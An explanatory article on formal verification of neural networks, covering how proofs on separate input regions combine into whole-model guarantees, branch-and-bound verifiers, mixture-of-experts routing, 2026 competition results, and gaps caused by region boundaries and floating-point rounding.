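# Do safety properties verified on input partitions compose into guarantees for the whole model?

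## What does it mean to verify a model piece by piece?

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a network's outputs stay within stated limits for every input in a stated range. Much of the early work dealt with safety-critical uses such as aircraft collision avoidance, where a good average score on test cases gives too little assurance. Proving a property of an entire network takes a lot of computation, often more than is feasible, so engineers split the job. They prove the property for one region of inputs at a time, examine one component of the model at a time, or evaluate the model separately on each kind of task. These partial results may or may not add up to a guarantee about everything the model does.

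### Networks and specifications

For verification, a neural network is a function that takes numbers as input and returns numbers as output. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. Verification research most often deals with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

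Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives a network small enough to read. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, has three ReLU units in the middle, and computes

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂).

The last two terms together always equal x₂, so the output is the larger of the two inputs. Bollig then keeps the structure and changes the weights. The new network maps (3, 2) to 3.049, (4, 9) to 9.026 and (4, 93) to 92.79. It seems to approximate the maximum, but we can't tell from three samples how large the error gets on other inputs, and it isn't obvious from the weights either.

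Proving something about a model requires a specification, an exact statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. For the first network, it might say that the output does not exceed 1.1 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Much of what people want from a model is hard to specify this exactly. Bollig remarks that anyone who could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a network to recognise dogs. Formal specifications therefore tend to concern limits, stability or fairness, and seldom whether the model is right.

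A cell is a piece of the input space that someone verifies or tests on its own, such as the square of inputs just described or one corner of it. A set of cells is a cover if every allowed input lies in at least one of them. A partition is a cover whose cells overlap at most on their edges.

### Proof, confidence and samples

People use "checked" to mean quite different things when they talk about a cell. A proof covers every input in the cell, including the infinitely many that will never be tested. The verifier, the program that searches for the proof, usually computes a range that contains every output the cell can produce and compares that range with the specification. If the range is wider than necessary, the verifier may raise a false alarm or stop without an answer. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. The record of a successful proof is called a certificate.

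Some certificates rest on random sampling, so they have a small, stated chance of being wrong. *CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes randomised smoothing, the usual method for text. It hides a random selection of the words, has the model classify the rest, repeats this many times and takes the most frequent label. If that label wins by a large enough margin, one can calculate a number d such that changing up to d words cannot change the winner. The certificate covers only the result of this vote, so a single run of the model on the full text may behave differently.

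Testing covers only the sampled inputs. Before anyone verified the networks of ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, judged this insufficient to show that the networks had no faults, since a bad input can always lie between the sampled ones. However, a single real counterexample is enough to refute a property.

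### Three ways to divide the work

ACAS Xu is also the standard case of division by input region. Each of its networks takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. A lower and an upper limit on each input define a box. In one of the boxes that Katz and colleagues used, the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying towards one's own aircraft at high speed. They proved for all 42 networks they tried that "clear of conflict" is never the best advice in that box. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) splits the input region into many such boxes and computes which advice the network can issue in each.

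A mixture of experts (MoE) is a network in which a router selects or weights several sub-networks, called experts, so it is well suited to being verified one expert at a time. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available language model, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, according to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026). One could verify separately that each expert's outputs are acceptable on the inputs it receives, and hope that the mixture's outputs are then acceptable too.

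Inputs can be divided by task, meaning what the user wants done. The developer of a general-purpose assistant may run one set of tests on medical questions, another on coding and another on agent work, in which the model takes actions such as running programs. Formal verification has done something similar on a small scale. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. One of the contest's benchmarks has two separate text classifiers, one for medical queries and one for people asking a chatbot whether it is a machine. The benchmark's designers took known sentences, generated rewordings with the same meaning, turned each into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around them. The verifier must show that every point in the box gets the right label. The category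 "medical questions" lacks the exact edges of such a box, so it is hard to say what covering it would mean.

### How a router works

Suppose a layer has four experts that would return 2, 4, 10 and 20 for a certain input. The router computes a score for each expert from the same input, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, say 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05.

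Dense weighting runs all four experts and takes the weighted sum:

0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 4.7.

Top-k routing runs only the k experts with the highest scores. With k = 2, the experts that would have returned 10 and 20 don't run. Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 gives 0.625 and 0.375, so the output is 0.625 × 2 + 0.375 × 4 = 2.75. With k = 1, the output is 2. Changing k changes the function the layer computes, even though the experts and their scores stay the same.

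*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces the dense form to 1991 work by Jacobs and colleagues. In that form, every added expert adds computation. Under top-k routing, computation depends mainly on k, so designers can add experts with little extra computation. Large language models have adopted this approach. For each token (a word or fragment of a word), Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of its 128 experts, and Kimi K2 runs 8 of 384.

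An expert's routing region is the set of inputs that the router sends to it. Under top-1 routing, each input belongs to one region, apart from ties, which Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) break at random in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*. Under top-2 routing, each input belongs to two regions. Under dense weighting, every expert processes every input, so dividing the work by expert does not divide the inputs.

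Dividing a model by expert also doesn't divide it by task. The router in a language model works on an internal list of numbers for one token at one layer, not on the user's whole question. A hundred-token answer from Qwen3-30B-A3B therefore takes 4,800 routing decisions, each with about 1.4 trillion possible selections of eight experts. The model may have no "medical expert". Li cautions that even an orderly spread of tokens across experts does not necessarily mean that the experts have specialised in a useful way.

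### Why people divide the work

The reason is cost. Katz and colleagues set out to show that, for ReLU networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given range leads to an output in another given range. NP-complete problems have solutions that are easy to check but that can, as far as anyone knows, take exponentially long to find. The argument builds logic out of ReLUs. Take three numbers q₁, q₂ and q₃, each either 0 or 1. The expression

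1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, which is exactly a logical "or". With units like this one can rewrite a classic hard puzzle, finding values that make a long list of three-way "or" statements all true, as a question about a network.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in that proof and found the problem hard even for networks with a single layer. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves the same for deep networks only four units wide. Proving that no bad input exists is the complementary problem. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it is coNP-hard, and so also intractable in the worst case, for networks with one hidden layer and one output. This holds on any region that contains a box, however small, so dividing the input space into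 smaller cells does not remove the worst-case difficulty.

Splitting the input helps a great deal in practice, and Bollig's maximum network shows why. The earlier specification requires the output to be at most 1.1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. A crude verifier bounds each term separately. The terms max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂) can each reach 1, and the third term is 0, so the upper bound is 2 and the proof fails. This bound is too loose because the first two terms never reach 1 together. Now cut the square into ten strips along x₂, each 0.1 wide. In the strip where x₂ runs from 0.3 to 0.4, the first term is at most 0.7 and the second at most 0.4, so their sum is at most 1.1. The same bound holds in every strip, which proves the specification for the whole square.

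A verifier can also split on the ReLU itself. If x₁ is at least x₂, the output is x₁; otherwise it is x₂. Either way it is at most 1, which is the exact answer. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains the general procedure, in which the verifier splits the problem in two when the bound is too loose, tries each half, and continues until every part has a proof or it finds a real counterexample. With n undecided ReLUs, there can be as many as 2ⁿ parts. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which could mean about 2 × 10⁹⁰ parts, more than any computer could work through. Most of those splits turn out to be unnecessary, but the verifier can still fail on large cells. Katz and colleagues ran out of time on a box that covered every possible angle and distances from 0 to 60,760 feet, which they attributed to the size of the box and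 the particular network.

Verifiers have improved a lot since then. In the 2026 competition, the best verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The organisers allowed just under two minutes for each ACAS Xu problem, some of which had originally taken days. But the same tool still timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness checks for image classifiers, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each.

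### What the pieces must satisfy

The kind of property being verified on each piece matters. A property is pointwise if it can be checked one input at a time, such as "the output never exceeds 1.1". Local robustness, which requires every input close to a fixed example to get that example's label, is also pointwise because only one input varies.

A relational property compares a model's outputs for two or more inputs. For example, global robustness requires that any two similar inputs, anywhere in the input space, give similar outputs. Fairness is often relational too, as when two loan applicants who differ only in gender should get the same decision.

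If the answer to each of these questions is yes, the proofs on separate cells combine into a proof for the whole model by a short covering argument.

1. Do the cells cover every allowed input? Most established verification benchmarks concern small neighbourhoods around known examples, or only part of the input range, so even a perfect score on them leaves other inputs unexamined.
2. Does the property concern one input at a time? Two similar inputs can fall into different cells, and then no proof about either cell has compared them.
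3. Is every certificate sound? Verifiers are programs, with bugs, and they calculate with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding left their own tool without a strict guarantee of soundness. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues list 94 results from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool in the main track, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.
4. Is the function in the proof the function that people run? Some database software finds records with a tree of small networks, in which the output of one network decides which network runs next. That switch was awkward or impossible for verification tools to handle, so the designers of one competition benchmark trained a single larger network to stand in for the tree. A proof about the stand-in leaves the original tree unverified.

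## When do proofs on separate input regions add up to a proof for the whole?

Proofs of a pointwise property on separate regions combine into a proof for every allowed input if the regions together cover all of those inputs. Every verifier that splits a problem relies on this argument.

Let f be the network and D the set of allowed inputs. For each input x, let S(x) be the set of outputs the specification allows. Let C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ be cells such that every input in D lies in at least one of them.

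Covering theorem: if f(x) lies in S(x) for every x in every cell, then f(x) lies in S(x) for every x in D.

To prove it, let x be any input in D. Because the cells cover D, some cell Cᵢ contains x. The proof for Cᵢ applies to every input in Cᵢ, including x, so f(x) lies in S(x). Since x was arbitrary, this holds for all of D.

The cells may overlap and differ in size, and different verifiers may handle different cells. If the cells have different upper bounds on the output, the largest bound holds for the whole model.

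A proof for D requires a proof for every cell. If a verifier proves 99,999 of 100,000 cells and runs out of time on the last, it has no proof for D, though any counterexample must lie in that last cell. When certificates have a small chance of being wrong, the errors accumulate across cells. If each certificate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a cover of 100,000 cells would contain about a hundred wrong certificates on average.

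### A worked example

The function f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) equals the absolute value of x, so f(x) is at most 1 for x between −1 and 1. But a verifier has to prove this bound using only the two ReLUs.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, bounds each term separately. If x lies in [−1, 1], each of the two terms lies in [0, 1], so the sum lies in [0, 2]. The upper end is above 1, so the method yields neither a proof nor a counterexample.

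Now we split the range at 0. On the left half, from −1 to 0, the first term is 0 and the second lies in [0, 1], so the sum lies in [0, 1]. On the right half, the second term is 0 and the first lies in [0, 1], so the sum again lies in [0, 1]. Both halves satisfy the property, so by the covering theorem the whole range does too.

As with Bollig's maximum network, the first attempt failed because the two terms never reach 1 at the same input. In general, on a cell from −a to b, where a and b are positive, the interval bound is a + b. The true maximum is the larger of a and b, so the error equals the smaller one. Cutting the cell shrinks a or b, and a cut at 0 removes the error.

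A worse cut also works, but the proof then needs three cells instead of two. If we cut at 0.5, the right-hand cell gives [0.5, 1], which is fine, but the left-hand cell gives [0, 1.5]. Cutting the left-hand cell at its midpoint, −0.25, gives [0.25, 1] and [0, 0.75], which completes the proof.

Better bounds can make a split unnecessary. When a ReLU's input lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its graph never rises above the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). For max(0, x) + max(0, −x) with x between −1 and 1, this gives max(0, x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and max(0, −x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and shows that the sum is at most 1, without a split. The leading verifiers use linear bounds of this kind, which preserve the two terms' shared dependence on x, and split only where the bounds are still too loose.

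### A tree of splits

Repeated splitting produces a tree. Its root is D, each split divides a cell into smaller ones, and the cells that need no further splitting are the leaves. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, proves that if the parts at every split together make up the cell they came from, and every leaf has a valid certificate, then the property holds on all of D. Whenever a cell containing an input is split, the input lies in at least one of the parts. Because the tree is finite, every input in D therefore lies in some leaf, and that leaf's certificate applies to it. Gokavarapu assumes that the parts don't overlap, but the safety argument works without this, so both halves in the worked example can contain 0.

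A leaf certificate can be a short piece of arithmetic. On the right half of the example the output is simply f = x. Suppose that a counterexample exists there with an output of at least 1.01. It would have to satisfy three inequalities:

f − x ≤ 0, x ≤ 1, −f ≤ −1.01.

Adding the inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.01, which is impossible. The same sum rules out every other output above 1. The list of multipliers for the inequalities, here 1, 1 and 1, is called a Farkas certificate. The other kind of leaf certificate in Gokavarapu's scheme combines the inequalities in the same way to derive the required bound directly.

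The leaf certificates and a record of the splits together form one proof of the property on D. A small separate program can check this proof, so users don't have to trust the verifier that found it. Gokavarapu only outlines experiments, so we don't know how large such proofs would be on realistic networks. The annual verification competition does not yet require these proofs, and Ladner and colleagues describe them as a longer-term goal.

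### Branch and bound

Most modern verifiers build this tree by branch and bound. They keep a list of unsettled cells, which at first contains only D.

1. It takes a cell from the list and computes bounds on the outputs.
2. If the bounds satisfy the specification, it records a certificate and is done with that cell.
3. If they don't, it picks an input that looks like a violation and runs the real network on it. If the output does violate the specification, the search ends with a counterexample.
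4. Otherwise it splits the cell and puts the parts on the list.
5. If the list becomes empty, the covering theorem gives a proof for D. If time runs out first, the result is "unknown".

In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), step 1 returns a number that measures the margin by which the bounds satisfy the specification. If the number is positive, the specification is proved for that cell.

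The verifier can split the inputs or the ReLUs. It splits inputs by cutting the box in half along one side. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes two common rules for choosing the side. One picks the widest side, which takes little compute but ignores how strongly the network depends on each input. The other estimates how much each cut would improve the bounds and picks the best.

To split a ReLU, the verifier treats two cases separately. In the active case, the number entering the unit is at least 0 and passes through unchanged. In the inactive case, it is at most 0 and the unit returns 0. Every input falls under at least one case, so the cases cover the cell and the theorem applies as before. The unit is linear within each case, so the verifier no longer has to approximate it. Many units don't need to be split because, as *Learning to Split* (2025) explains, the bounds often show that a unit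 is always active or always inactive in the current cell.

Splitting a ReLU can succeed where splitting inputs never quite does. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use as a running example the network

max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂),

with both inputs between 0 and 1. The true maximum is 2, and interval arithmetic gives 3. The first unit is always active, so only the second is in doubt. The straight-line bound replaces it by (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and gives a maximum of 2.5, at x₁ = x₂ = 1. The real network returns 2 there, so this is not a counterexample to the property "at most 2". The false excess comes from the second unit, which contributes 0.5 in the approximation and 0 in reality. Gokavarapu uses such discrepancies to decide which units need exact treatment.

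If we split that unit, the output is 2x₁ in the active case and x₁ + x₂ in the inactive case. Neither can exceed 2, so these two cases complete the proof. Boxes do worse here because the two cases meet along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, which the edges of a box can't follow. If we cut the square into small squares of side h, the one in the corner at (1, 1) always contains points on both sides of the diagonal, and its straight-line bound is 2 + h/2. This bound approaches 2 as h shrinks but never reaches it.

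The order in which the verifier visits the cells also affects how long verification takes. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses existing methods to choose which ReLU to split, but changes which subproblem comes next. With a good order, the verifier can find a counterexample much sooner. The order helps less when the property is true, because a proof has to settle every leaf.

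### Reusing facts between cells

A verifier that starts over on each cell repeats a lot of work. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this repetition by storing conflicts, which are combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that no counterexample can have.

Suppose a verifier searches the first worked example for inputs whose output is above 0.5. Both units can be active only if x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0, so x = 0 and the output is 0. "Both active" is therefore a conflict. It stays a conflict in every smaller cell, because removing inputs cannot make an impossible combination possible. The verifier can therefore pass conflicts down the tree without checking them again.

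It can't pass them between sibling regions. For example, no input in the right half of the range both produces an output above 0.5 and leaves the first unit inactive, but x = −1 in the left half does both.

Facts can also pass from the parts of a cell to the parent cell, but only if every part contributes. Gokavarapu's merge rule takes a proved upper bound from each of the two parts and assigns the larger one to the parent. In the worked example, each half has the bound 1, so the parent's bound drops from 2 to 1. Gokavarapu adds that the verifier may reuse the merged bound globally, but the proof supports this only inside the parent cell.

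Elsaleh and colleagues tested the reuse of conflicts in the verifier Marabou. For input splitting, they used 680 verification problems from training a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. Marabou solved 189 without splitting, so the comparison covers the other 491. Marabou first spent five seconds on each problem. If that wasn't enough, it halved the widest input range and gave each half one and a half times as long, repeating this as needed for up to 20 minutes in total. Reusing conflicts cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, and Marabou solved all 491 problems instead of 489.

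The second test was to find the largest change to a handwritten digit that provably leaves its label the same. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, but Marabou still finished only 185 of 1,000 digits within the time limit, up from 160. These savings are useful, but halving every cell doubles the number of cells, so a 1.9-fold speed-up offsets roughly one more round of splitting.

### What splitting costs

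The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If we cut each of the five input ranges of an ACAS Xu network into ten slices, we get 10⁵ = 100,000 boxes. At two seconds per box, checking them all takes about 56 hours on one machine, and several machines can share the work. A small picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. Cutting each pixel's range once, into a dark and a bright half, makes 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶, which is too many for any computer to check.

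Branch and bound avoids the full grid by splitting cells only where the bounds are too loose. That still isn't enough for images, where *Order Leading Exploration* calls input splitting intractable. Splitting ReLUs scales better because the number of cases depends on how many units could be either active or inactive within the cell, not on the number of pixels. Most units stay in one state throughout a small cell, but most may switch between states when the cell covers the whole input space.

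The number of possible text inputs is finite but too large to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every text in the worst case. Verifiers that read the weights can avoid this, just as they can handle the infinitely many points in a box. The paper proposes restricting the claim to sets of texts with a simple formal description, such as all texts that match a given pattern.

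### What verifiers can do in 2026

The 2026 competition shows how many problems this approach can settle in practice. In the main track, 13 tools faced problems from 24 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 92%, and none of its answers were marked incorrect. Its developers at Stony Brook University wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT came third with 79%.

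SuperSimple, an entrant that never splits, shows how much splitting contributes. It searches for a counterexample, tries linear bounds, and stops if neither works. It settled 46% of the problems. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139. Splitting does not explain the whole gap, because SuperSimple also ran on hardware that is slower for this kind of work.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on eight of the benchmarks.

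| Benchmark | Parameters | Numbers per input | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft advice | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| cersyve, control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| safeNLP, medical and chatbot sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet, small pictures | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
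| CIFAR-100, small pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters is a weak predictor of how hard a problem is. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Each property covers a limited change to one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, with two or three layers each, but they contain functions that are harder to bound than ReLUs. Large language models are also transformers, and they are far larger than any network in the competition.

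These shares don't measure how often a verifier would succeed on ordinary inputs, because the CIFAR-100 and vision transformer benchmarks exclude problems that a simple method could already solve. The vision transformer benchmark also excludes problems for which its designers found a counterexample, so it is poor at exposing false proofs. A tool called ACT reported all 200 vision transformer properties as proved, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. But ACT settled only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 problems and gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the main track, so I would not treat its perfect score as established.

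### Small neighbourhoods are not a cover

Most of the image benchmarks concern local robustness around a known image. The vision transformer benchmark, for example, uses CIFAR-10 images. Each consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and each number may change by up to 1/255 in either direction. The allowed inputs form a box with sides of 2/255, which fills (2/255)³⁰⁷² of the input space, or about one part in 10⁶⁴⁶⁸. Proving the property around all 10,000 test images would still leave almost all of the input space uncovered.

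Nearly all of this space is noise that no camera would produce, but real pictures fall outside the boxes too. A change of 1/255 is a single step of brightness. A second photograph of the same dog will differ from the first by more than one step in at least some pixels, and one such pixel puts it outside the box. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, consider it very likely that a deployed network will receive inputs that aren't close to any known ones.

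Local proofs still support a statistical claim. One CIFAR-10 classifier in the competition report labels 83.5% of the test pictures correctly. For 66% of the test pictures, it is correct and provably keeps the same label when each pixel value changes by up to 2/255. We can expect similar percentages for new pictures from the same source, but we can't tell from these figures which ones will be the exceptions.

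Full covers exist for systems with few inputs. The cersyve benchmark has controllers with states of two to six numbers, and the verifier has to prove the property for every state within fixed limits. Three tools settled all 12 problems, proving six and refuting six.

When a network takes camera images, engineers can try to reduce the number of input variables. Another benchmark, LinearizeNN, puts an image generator in front of a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The generator produces the runway view from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variations in the surroundings. A four-dimensional box is easy to split, and the leading verifiers settled all 60 problems. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

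Global specifications must cover arbitrary inputs, but we know the right labels only near known pictures. Boetius and Leue therefore use properties that need no labels, for example that raising a certain input never raises a certain output, or that similar inputs get similar outputs. These properties are relational, meaning that they compare the network's outputs on different inputs. To check them with an ordinary verifier, Boetius and Leue place copies of the network side by side and treat the combined inputs as a single, longer one. Splitting then requires many more boxes. For a five-input network, using two copies increases the grid from 100,000 boxes to 10 billion. Boetius and Leue describe the method but report no experiments.

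TwoSafe, a tool by Athavale and colleagues, tracks two similar inputs through the network together and bounds the difference between them, which gives much tighter results than bounding each separately. It handles networks with 500 ReLUs in a layer, or with six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs, whereas the best earlier method managed 15 ReLUs. Two of the test cases are in practical use, one for classifying particles at CERN and the other for recognising human activities from wearable sensors. The guarantee covers the whole input range but applies only when the network is confident about both inputs. Athavale and colleagues found that stricter versions fail even for networks that seem secure, and suggest that people could review low-confidence cases by hand.

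Developers can also design the network so that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. This limit holds for all inputs, so there is no need to split the input space. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this approach suits language models badly. The limits of successive layers multiply into a very loose overall limit, and a tight limit would stop the model from switching sharply between words, which it needs to do to follow exact rules.

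## What goes wrong at the boundaries between regions?

The covering theorem requires that the cells include every allowed input and that the proofs apply to the function actually run. Either condition can fail by a tiny amount. Two neighboring cells may both omit the single point between them, or rounding may push an output just past a limit that the network satisfies in exact arithmetic.

### Missing edges

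Suppose the allowed inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, and we split this range into two cells at 0.5. If one proof covers the inputs below 0.5 and another covers those above it, neither covers 0.5 itself. These cells are half-open because each includes only its outer end. The usual fix is to use closed cells, which include all their edges. Neighbouring cells then share an edge, which the covering theorem allows.

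For closed boxes, we can detect gaps by adding up volumes. Suppose finitely many closed boxes lie inside a closed box B whose sides all have positive length. If the inner boxes overlap at most on their boundaries, and their volumes add up to the volume of B, then they cover B.

To prove this, suppose that some point p of B lies in none of the boxes. Each box is closed, so p is a positive distance from it. There are finitely many boxes, so one of these distances is the smallest; call it r. No box then contains any point of B less than r away from p. These points form a region with positive volume, even if p is a corner of B, because every side of B is longer than 0. Since the boxes don't overlap, their total volume is the volume they fill together, which is at most the volume of B minus the volume of this region. But we assumed that the total equals the volume of B, so no such p exists.

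All the conditions are necessary. The two half-open cells above have a total length of 1 and still omit 0.5. The intervals [0, 0.6] and [0.2, 0.6] also have a total length of 1, but they overlap and leave out everything above 0.6. The infinitely many closed intervals [1/2, 1], [1/4, 1/2], [1/8, 1/4] and so on have a total length of 1 but omit 0. If a specification fixes one of the inputs, B has a side of length 0 and every volume is 0, so we have to compare volumes over only the remaining inputs.

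A gap in the proofs at the boundary between two regions is often harmless. Suppose f is continuous, meaning that we can keep the change in its output as small as we like by making the change in its input small enough. Suppose the proofs show that f(x) is at most 1 for every x in the range except 0.5. If f(0.5) were 1.2, then f would exceed 1.1 at all inputs close enough to 0.5, which contradicts the proofs. The same argument rules out every other value above 1, so f(0.5) is at most 1. The argument doesn't work for a strict bound such as "below 1". For example, f(x) = 1 − |x − 0.5| is continuous and below 1 everywhere except at 0.5, where it equals 1.

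ReLU networks are continuous in exact arithmetic, but functions with steps are not. For example, a controller might steer around an obstacle using an input x that is negative if the obstacle is to the left and positive if it is to the right. The controller outputs 1 (steer right) when x is negative, −1 (steer left) when x is positive, and 0 (go straight) when x is 0. The specification requires a steering command of size at least 1. The controller meets it on the cells x < 0 and x > 0, but at x = 0, which neither cell includes, it drives straight into the obstacle.

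The two proofs could not both hold for a continuous controller. Its output would have to pass through every value between 1 and −1, so it would break the specification at inputs inside the cells.

Steps also occur in real systems. Ladner and colleagues include traffic-sign classifiers from a class of networks that restrict weights, activations or both to −1 and 1. The output of a mixture-of-experts model can jump where its router switches experts, and the angle to another aircraft jumps from −π to π as that aircraft passes directly behind. Functions with such steps need a proof at every edge.

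### The program that cuts the regions

A mistake in the code that splits the input space can drop part of it without warning. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, aimed to rule out such mistakes in VERAPAK, a verification framework written in Python. VERAPAK splits undecided regions as branch and bound does, but relies on a separate verifier that users can replace. Davis and colleagues therefore concentrated on the splitting code.

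This code cuts a chosen number of sides, M, into d equal slices each, which produces dᴹ smaller boxes. With four slices per side, a rectangle measuring 10 by 8 becomes 16 rectangles measuring 2.5 by 2. Davis and colleagues modelled the procedure in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic prover for checking that a program meets stated conditions. They proved that:

- the procedure produces exactly dᴹ boxes, all inside the original one;
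- the boxes overlap at most on their edges;
- their volumes add up exactly to the original volume;
- the search eventually ends, even if the verifier never reaches a verdict.

The first three results imply, by the volume argument above, that the boxes cover the original box if all its sides are longer than 0.

The last result depends on the finite precision of computers, because an exact interval can be halved forever. The smallest positive number in the common 32-bit floating-point format is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, so Davis and colleagues allow at most 149 halvings of a side of length 1. Each region in the model has a count of remaining cuts that falls with every cut, so the splitting must end. It may still take too long to be useful, since even with one input, 149 rounds of halving could produce 2¹⁴⁹ regions, or about 7 × 10⁴⁴.

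The model has about 100 lines of core logic and 300 lines that help the prover, which checks everything in 2 minutes and 8 seconds. Davis and colleagues assume that a sorting routine from the Python library NumPy works as documented and that the separate verifier is sound.

The Dafny model uses exact real numbers, while the Python program rounds. Davis and colleagues compared the two by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically varied inputs. They generated 100,000 boxes, checked the program's results against the conditions from the proof, and found no violations. Exact comparisons would have raised false alarms because of rounding, so the checks allow a relative error of 10⁻⁴ and an absolute error of 10⁻⁵ (the appendix gives 10⁻⁷ for the absolute error).

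These tolerances leave room for gaps, and the published pseudocode shows how one can arise. It finds the upper edge of a slice by adding one slice width to the lower edge, but finds the lower edge of the next slice by multiplying the slice width by the number of slices already passed. The two results agree in exact arithmetic but can differ in 64-bit arithmetic. If we cut the range from 0 to 1 into ten slices, the sixth slice ends just below 0.6 and the seventh starts just above it, so the exact number 0.6 lies in neither.

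No 64-bit number lies between those two edges either, so the gap doesn't affect a network that receives only 64-bit inputs, though the guarantee then holds only for those inputs. A program can avoid the gap by calculating each inner edge once and using it for both neighbouring regions.

The fuzzing checks would also accept much larger gaps. For a box of volume 1, they accept pieces with a total volume of 0.9999. With a one-dimensional input, the pieces could leave out an interval 0.0001 wide, which near 0.6 contains about 1,700 different 32-bit floating-point numbers.

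The absolute tolerance matters more when there are many inputs. A box for a 784-pixel image, with sides of length 0.5, has a volume of about 10⁻²³⁶. If the check multiplies the sides, it treats any two volumes this small as equal. The volume check would then pass even if every slice were only half as wide as it should be, and so would the checks on the number, position and overlap of the boxes. The fuzzing is therefore good evidence against gross errors in the Python code, such as a wrong number of boxes, but weak evidence that the boxes leave no gaps.

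### The exact network and the one that runs

Even if the cells fit together perfectly, the proofs may apply to a slightly different function from the one people run, because verification usually treats the network's arithmetic as exact, while computers round the result of nearly every operation.

The 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but just above that only every second one. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ therefore gives 2²⁴ again, and

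2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0.

The answer is 1 in both exact and 64-bit arithmetic. The order of the operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 even in 32-bit arithmetic.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output of the exact network, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can produce. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

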